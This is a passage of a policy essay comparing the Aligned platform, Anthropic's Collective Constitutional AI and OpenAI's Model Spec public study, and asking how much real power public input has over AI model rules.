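The results depend heavily on the simulation's assumption that all model developers are honest. By default, developers hold half of the committee's seats, and randomly drawn citizens fill the other half, so if half of those citizens are bad, the committee is still 75% good. When at least 75% of citizens were bad, typically none of the rules that the committee adopted were harmless if developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, but nearly all were harmless if developers held three quarters.

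So the protection comes largely from trusting the companies, which is what Shaotran wanted to avoid. The paper acknowledges that reserving so many seats reduces citizens' power. It also gives each rule a hidden label, harmful or harmless, which honest committee members identify correctly 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and 75% of the committee is honest, a harmful rule would get 17 or 18 of the 50 votes on average, short of the 25 it needs. But real committee members influence one another and share blind spots, and many disputed rules have no correct label.

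The type of attack also matters. The process tolerated 55% bad citizens when they proposed harmful rules, and 80% when they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. Flooding did its damage by causing delays. The committee could consider only 20 items per round, so even with no attackers, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end and only 77% of harmless proposals had made it into the constitution.

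### What would have to scale

Shaotran and colleagues conclude that the platform "naturally scales", which is believable for the software. The saved run in Energize AI's notebook took nine seconds. Community Notes had applied the same basic formula to 127 million ratings by January 2025, which is much stronger evidence than a test with 680 people. The code would still need some rewriting for a very large site, because it gives every possible pair of user and guideline a cell in one table, and a million users with 10,000 guidelines would need 10 billion cells.

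More users do not necessarily mean more ratings per guideline. If the average person proposes one guideline and rates 20, the average guideline gets 20 ratings, whether the site has 680 users or 680 million. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, Community Notes averaged nearly 70 ratings per note, yet 88.1% of notes were still waiting for more ratings or wider agreement. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found almost the same share and suggests that some notes never get five ratings, while others never win support from a diverse enough group. Aligned would probably have to limit proposals or merge similar ones as it grew.

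Repeating the rounds to account for changing opinions would add to participants' workload. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 63% of Community Notes authors in early 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% in late 2024. Volunteers whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, and people whose guidelines never pass might similarly lose interest.

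The test offers even less evidence about coverage of languages and countries. Shaotran and colleagues call Aligned a platform for "global governance", but their abstract names no country or language. The Collective Dialogues presenter said the team had started with the United States because it was easier, and that reaching a globally representative group was still a hard, unsolved problem.

People's time is harder to scale than software. Collective Dialogues used AI tools to complete in two weeks a deliberative process that might take six months in peacekeeping work, so some of the delay is avoidable. OpenAI reported that taking part in such sessions made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. Aligned asks mainly for quick ratings, and the 93% does not measure how people would have rated the same guidelines after an hour of discussion.

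## How Anthropic and OpenAI have used public input

A constitution affects a model's behavior only if a company trains the model on it or otherwise uses it. The effect of any public-input project therefore depends on whether and how the company uses the public's answers, and on who can block a proposal before it reaches the model.

Aligned's public process ended when the software published the constitution. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team that would run pilots using the grant teams' prototypes to steer its models. But OpenAI's August 2025 report on a large public study doesn't mention Aligned. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that its researchers believed theirs was the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public, which suggests that no lab had trained one on Aligned's constitution by then. It is unclear whether any lab has done so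 since.

### Anthropic's public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* is the closest comparison because its researchers trained a model on the public's input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 Americans to write and vote on principles using Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

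The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and proposals they thought a constitution could not put into effect. One such proposal was "The AI should report illegal activity", which a chatbot in 2023 could not do. An AI agent with access to email could do it today, so removing that statement now would prevent participants from voting on a question that people currently dispute.

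Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' estimated rates of agreement, which is a simpler form of bridging than Aligned's. A statement that 80% of each group supports scores 0.64, while one with full support in one group and none in the other scores 0. Group size doesn't affect the score, so a small group can block a statement that a much larger group supports.

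The cutoff was 0.723, which would have excluded the statement with 80% support in each group. This number came from matching the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not from a standard of public agreement. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, because they thought training was more likely to work on a document of similar length and density.

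The researchers then merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports a final count of 75 principles. To limit their own influence, the researchers had several people merge the statements independently and changed the wording as little as they could. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

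About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept the rest of the training the same. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The two models scored nearly the same on language understanding (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and math (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful but judged the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. That gap was barely statistically significant at 22 Elo points, which means winning about 53% of comparisons.

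Some of the models' answers differed in ways that fit their constitutions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and because they trained only one model on each, chance may explain some of the gap in bias. The experiment is still good evidence that a model trained on public rules need not be less capable.

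*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects to majority rule here partly because people use AI in private. It notes that the two groups were sharply divided over whether AI should prioritize marginalized communities and whether it should put the common good above individual rights, and that the majority won on a number of divisive statements.

The selection method addresses part of this objection. A statement could reach 0.723 only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it, so the statements that most divided the groups couldn't enter the constitution on their own. But leaving out a dispute doesn't make the model neutral on it, because the rest of its training will still push its answers one way or another. Also, up to 28% of a group might not support a rule that then applied to them. The essay raises the possibility of letting people set the values of the AI they use.

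Anthropic was free to keep the public constitution as a research experiment. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites an October 2023 New York Times report that Claude still had the constitution Anthropic had written. The company continues to write Claude's constitution itself, and the 2023 experiment gave the public no ongoing power to amend it.

Claude's constitution has also become harder to write by vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. People can approve or reject a sentence about medical advice fairly easily, but it is much harder to assemble a coherent character from sentences that different people approved separately.

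### OpenAI's study of its Model Spec

OpenAI's collective alignment work collects public views and uses them to shape its models. OpenAI started instead from the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, and looked for places where the public disagreed. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English.

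OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. They did not write rules or read the Spec.

To compare these views with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

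The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier training on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences. Because OpenAI chose the prompts, participants could not raise a subject it had left out, whereas participants on Aligned or Polis could.

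OpenAI then tried two methods of turning opinions about particular answers into general rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher inferred that people would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But no researcher could read the answers of a million people. Neither method included asking the participants whether the proposed rules were what they meant.

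### Which changes OpenAI accepted

The proposals then went to internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on a news site, OpenAI updated its guidance on political content. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and deferred a change on erotica. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists both the tailored political content and the erotica change as deferred.

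The worry about targeting is reasonable, because a participant who likes one persuasive message has not considered what happens when a model writes a different one for each of several million voters. OpenAI similarly points out that participants judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. These are good reasons not to treat participants' rankings as decisions. But these omissions are also faults in the study's design, and OpenAI could have explained the risks to participants and asked them again.

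OpenAI said that changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy would be less likely to succeed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a top level of hard rules that neither users nor developers who build on the model can override. Most of these are prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophic harm, physical harm, or violations of the law. Users and developers can change the defaults below them, such as tone or objectivity.

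It makes sense to be more careful with the hard rules, since a mistake in one could be dangerous and users cannot correct it. But this means the public has the most influence over defaults, which users can already change, and the least over the hard rules, which they cannot. Public input on defaults still matters because many people never change them, though it gives the public much less power than writing a constitution would.

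Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group of staff from across its departments approves the final version. In 2025, the reviewers considered the public's preferences alongside changes already under way, so the adoption of a proposal does not prove that the public caused the change.

### What the CoVal dataset adds

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released the study's roughly 15,000 criteria, which cover 986 prompts, in *CoVal*. The criteria show what people wanted from an answer and how strongly they wanted it, while a ranking shows only which answer they preferred. Aligned's ratings could not record this detail.

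The full version of the dataset also keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another was that it should give Islamic context to explain the practice. A shorter version, which has up to four compatible criteria per prompt, omits both. Its criteria for this prompt are a neutral tone, cited facts, some mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

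They turned the criteria into a score for any new answer. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so widely rated criteria count slightly more. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so each of those has a single rating. One person's 10 counts as much as an average of 5 from sixteen people. Aligned had a similar weakness with guidelines that had only five ratings, though here nothing becomes a rule as a result.

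In a second study with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs of answers. The criteria therefore reflect some of what people want, and they also applied to participants who had not taken part in the first study. But they predict a group's preferences better than an individual's, which is a reason for caution about using them to set one default for everyone.

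Hitzig and colleagues intend the scores to diagnose gaps between models and people. They caution that a higher score isn't always better, because a popular criterion may conflict with safety or intellectual freedom. They also say the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. Outsiders can now check how OpenAI interpreted the public's answers, but the dataset does not oblige the company to act on them.

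### The Model Spec since October 2026

OpenAI reorganized the Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them; developers direct their applications within those boundaries; and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Under this arrangement, members of the public have a say only as customers, each over their own conversations.

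Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec itself as the only source of instructions at the highest level. But OpenAI did move guidance on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level to one that users can override. OpenAI thus decides both what the rules are and which ones count as firm boundaries, and a rule's level affects how much weight public opinion about it will get.

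A public vote on the five values would reveal little. Mowshowitz observes that few people would disagree with them, but that they often conflict. The vote would probably produce something like Aligned's 93% support without settling what to do when the values conflict. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help with difficult cases. CoVal's prompts would be a good source of harder examples, since OpenAI wrote them to be contentious.

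It is hard to tell how far public input shaped the October revision. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI will keep improving the Spec as it learns from research, real-world use and feedback, but mentions no survey. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. This request comes after publication and includes no promise to adopt the comments.

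OpenAI said in March 2026 that many earlier changes had come from public feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather democratic input, and that it was investing in collective alignment. So the work was continuing then, but it's unclear from this whether the team announced in 2024 still exists as a separate group.

### Who has the last word

| | Aligned | *Collective Constitutional AI* | OpenAI's 2025 study |
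|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 680 people | 1,002 people in a representative US sample | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they produced | Guidelines and ratings | Statements and votes | Rankings, reasons and rated criteria |
| How organizers combined it | Bridging formula | Agreement across two groups, then editing | AI models and researchers drafted changes to the Spec |
| Did a lab train a model on it? | No known case | Yes, a research model | Only through changes adopted in the Spec |
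| Who had the last word | Any lab that considered using it | Anthropic, on any use in Claude | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

In all three projects, a company could reject the result. Critics call a consultation "participation washing" when it makes a decision look legitimate without giving the people consulted any power over it. This criticism can apply even to a company that sincerely wants to hear from the public, because its survey may still mainly improve its reputation.

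OpenAI's study is open to the charge because the company names greater legitimacy as a key goal but controls both the questions and the outcome. The finding that people mostly agree with the Spec is also convenient for OpenAI, which wrote it. But OpenAI published the data, acknowledged that a heavily automated process might not provide enough legitimacy, and reported rejecting some proposals. A company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do any of this. The charge applies less to Anthropic's experiment because its participants did write the rules for a model, although the public used a different one.

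The labs can reply that they remain responsible for safety and for obeying the law, whatever a survey finds. This is a strong reason to keep a veto over the hard rules. If a thousand people approved a rule that helped someone build a weapon, the company should refuse it. It is a much weaker reason to keep a veto over defaults such as how readily a chatbot takes sides or how blunt it is, because the public's choice there would seldom endanger anyone or break a law.

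A lab could therefore give up some power while keeping its responsibility. It could name a set of defaults in advance, commit to adopting whatever a representative group decides about them, and publish a specific safety or legal reason for any exception. The milestones in *The Democracy Levels* suggest how to extend such a commitment. OpenAI's 2025 process already had most of what this would require, including a record of which proposals failed, but OpenAI did not promise before the results came in which proposals it would accept.
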